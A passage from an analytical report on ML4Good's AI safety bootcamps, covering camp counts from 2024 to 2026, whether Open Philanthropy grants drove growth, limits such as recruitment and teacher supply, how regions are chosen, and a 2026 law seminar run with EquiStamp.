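Most of the announced camps probably went ahead, but the list above is incomplete. ML4Good said in early 2025 that it had run 11 camps, and only nine of those listed were scheduled before then. The two missing camps were probably in France.

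ML4Good's call for the May and June 2025 camps does not list Italy as a host country, but its slightly later call for the first governance camp does. One of the two European camps in the first call may have been in Italy, since that call named only their regions.

The 12 camps of 2025 are also hard to confirm. Five have dates, or six if Italy was a separate camp. ML4Good told a reader that it thought it would run a German camp by the end of the year, in addition to the Western European one, but hadn't decided. Around the same time, Oliveira was planning a camp in Canada, which was later dated June 2026. So ML4Good may have run fewer than 12 camps in 2025.

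The count for 2026 is ten ordinary camps and the law seminar. In its call for the autumn camps, ML4Good (2026) also expected to add a camp in East Asia, which would bring the total to 12.

### Did the grants cause the growth?

The camps are free to attend, so each one needs funding. It is harder to tell whether a shortage of money kept the number of camps down.

The evidence that money shaped the early camps is mixed. Open Philanthropy's grants to the German and British hosts paid for four named camps, and volunteers probably couldn't have housed and fed 20 people for ten days without them. But the other five camps before 2025 have no confirmed grant of their own. These include the first camps in France, Switzerland and Brazil, so ML4Good started in three of its first five countries without any known earmarked money. EffiSciences' general funds may have paid for some of these camps. Still,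 organisers often seem to have been willing to run a camp before there was a dedicated grant for it.

The evidence that money shaped the number of camps is stronger for 2025. The January grant would have paid for about four and a half camps at the average cost, and ML4Good announced four between April and July. This may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the January grant covering the first half of the year. If it did, ML4Good would have needed the two-year grant, or similar funding, for the other eight camps.

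ML4Good evidently wanted to expand before it received the two-year grant, so the grant is unlikely to have prompted the idea. Applications for its camp in Colombia closed on 28 February 2025, and those for the next two camps closed on 31 March. By February, ML4Good had also set itself up to employ staff. The grant probably came in late spring or summer.

It is harder to tell whether the plan for 12 camps came before the grant. Oliveira mentioned the plan before the July governance camp, so she may have been speaking shortly before or after the award. The plan may well have been part of ML4Good's application, in which case the grant made it affordable but didn't cause it.

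ML4Good announced roughly as many camps for 2026 as it had planned for 2025, even though 2026 was the first full year of its two-year grant. This suggests that more money did not lead directly to more camps, although there was some growth if ML4Good ran well under 12 camps in 2025. The grant provides about enough each year for 12 average camps and little else, so the size of the programme matches the size of the grant.

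That match could mean that ML4Good would run 20 camps a year if someone paid for them, or that it asked for the amount it thought it could use well. The grant application would probably show which is right, but it isn't public.

Oliveira's interview supports the second reading. Her remark that she had "no complaints" about funds is fairly weak evidence, since few people in her position would complain in public about their main funder. Her answer to Gaspar's open question about bottlenecks is stronger evidence, because she talked about recruitment and logistics and did not mention money. Money was probably necessary for the jump from about four camps a year to about 12, but other things have probably limited the number since.

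### Limits other than money

Oliveira found it hard to reach motivated people outside the circles that already knew about ML4Good, even though a typical camp has about seven applicants for every place. She said the growing number of camps made this harder, as each one needs another 20 good participants.

ML4Good still relies on those circles in its 2026 calls. For the spring camps, it said referrals were one of the most useful things the effective altruism community could offer. For the autumn camps, it looked for people who had already taken a first step into AI safety, such as a BlueDot course or university group events.

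*Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* describes a participant who was a mid-career project manager with no background in machine learning, the sort of person ML4Good now says it wants. But they had already read a book by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, and they found the camp on its job board. Lawyers and former consultants also attended, so the camp attracted a mix of professions, but it is unclear how many of them came from outside the usual networks.

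More money for advertising might help, but Oliveira said ML4Good had not worked out what message to use or where to find these people. Until it does, a bigger advertising budget could mostly bring in more applicants like those it already gets.

The other limit she named was overlapping camps, and in spring 2026 every camp except the Canadian one overlapped with another. The two South African camps had identical dates, and the Western European camp was still running for their first three days. In May, the European governance camp and the Central European technical camp overlapped for seven days. Running two camps in the same country at once may save money on the venue and the cook, but camps on different continents need separate teams.

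The four autumn camps did not overlap, and there were at least three clear days between each camp and the next. ML4Good may have spread them out because of the trouble in spring, or because three of the four were in one country and could share staff. September was still crowded, with the law seminar, the UK camp and the first French camps.

The supply of teachers probably also limits the number of camps, although Oliveira did not describe it as a limit. Each camp has one teacher and two to four assistants, so 12 camps a year need 36 to 60 teaching contracts. ML4Good can pay people to fill them, but new teachers take time to train. Oliveira connected this training with expansion into Southeast Asia and North America. The autumn call invited people already working in AI safety to teach as a break from their usual routine, which suggests that many of the teachers have other jobs and limited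 time.

### What decides where camps happen

ML4Good says in its application form that each camp is meant to serve its region, both to reduce travel and to build connections and communities there. It repeats this rule in its *Autumn '26 Re-application*, a form for people who had passed selection for an earlier camp but could not attend.

The rule is based on where people live rather than their nationality. For example, the participant in Lyon was an Indian living in Germany. The rule is also fairly loose, since people who are unsure whether they fit a region can apply anyway. Those whose region has no camp can register their interest.

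This approach seems to have begun with the permanent organisation. In 2024 ML4Good advertised camps for the "UK" and "Germany", and in 2025 for "West Europe" and "Central Europe". One likely reason for the change is that a central team can look for a venue anywhere in a region, whereas a local group usually organises a camp where its members live. ML4Good has not said that this is the reason.

The role of local organisers is only partly documented. ML4Good had a local partner in Colombia and, according to *Spring '26 bootcamps*, in South Africa. It is reasonable to infer that ML4Good chose these countries because they already had local groups, but it could have picked the countries first and then looked for partners. Its website also had a form for people who wanted a camp in their own country, so demand may have had some influence.

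In the early years, grants probably went where organisers wanted to run camps. The money for Germany and Britain went to organisations that had asked for it, and a funder that works from applications can only pay for camps in countries where someone applies. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy told ML4Good which countries to choose, and the 2025 grants do not specify any.

Low cost does not seem to have decided where ML4Good holds its camps. Camps in Brazil and Colombia are cheaper, but Oliveira did not say that ML4Good went there for that reason. Latin America has had only one known camp in each of those two countries, and neither of the 2026 calls includes one there. ML4Good has kept returning to Britain and has announced a camp in Canada, though neither country is cheap.

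ML4Good's choices of new countries have only loosely matched its hopes. The participant in the 2024 German camp had heard of ambitions for India, the US and the Philippines. ML4Good instead went to Singapore, probably its first camp in Asia, and then announced Canada. Both countries are in regions that Oliveira mentioned, which suggests that ML4Good picks a region first and chooses a country later, when it knows who can help and what is available.

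### The law seminar of September 2026

The European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law took ML4Good to a new profession rather than a new country. ML4Good and EquiStamp, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, ran this five-day course for senior professionals.

According to Hernandez, the teaching followed an AI system from training and evaluation to agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and safeguards. At each stage, participants related the material to their own work, such as buying AI products, assessing risks and checking suppliers' safety claims. ML4Good's ordinary governance camps spend more time on public policy and AI safety careers. The seminar was for people who already had relevant jobs, so they did not need to be placed in new ones afterwards.

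*AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners*, by EquiStamp's head of legal, argues that a law on AI has little effect until somebody inside a company works out how to follow it, and that this work often falls to privacy and compliance staff who know little about AI safety. She cites an industry survey in which more than half of the respondents designing AI governance were building it on top of their privacy programmes.

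One reader objected that if very powerful AI is coming soon, only a few companies' governance is likely to matter. She replied that lawyers who advise banks, telecoms companies and other large customers can steer their spending towards safer AI. This could work, but only if customers can tell which products are safer and AI companies care enough about those customers to change what they do. The reader thought the plan suited a longer timescale, which is a fair criticism given that ML4Good's board wants people who can contribute quickly.

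The partnership may have helped ML4Good more by bringing in participants than by providing money. Most of the group were the kind of newcomers Oliveira had struggled to find. EquiStamp's head of legal already knew this profession, had organised training for corporate AI governance staff, and publicised the seminar herself. Senior lawyers can also take five days off more easily than eight.

It is unclear who paid for the seminar. EquiStamp's head of legal wrote that her employer backed her work on it, which probably means the company contributed at least her time, but she did not mention the venue, the meals or the other teachers. The advertised teaching fee shows there was a budget for staff, but not where it came from. The money may have come from the two-year grant, although the seminar fits the grant's stated purpose poorly. Most likely, ML4Good covered most of the running costs and EquiStamp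 lent staff, but this is a guess.
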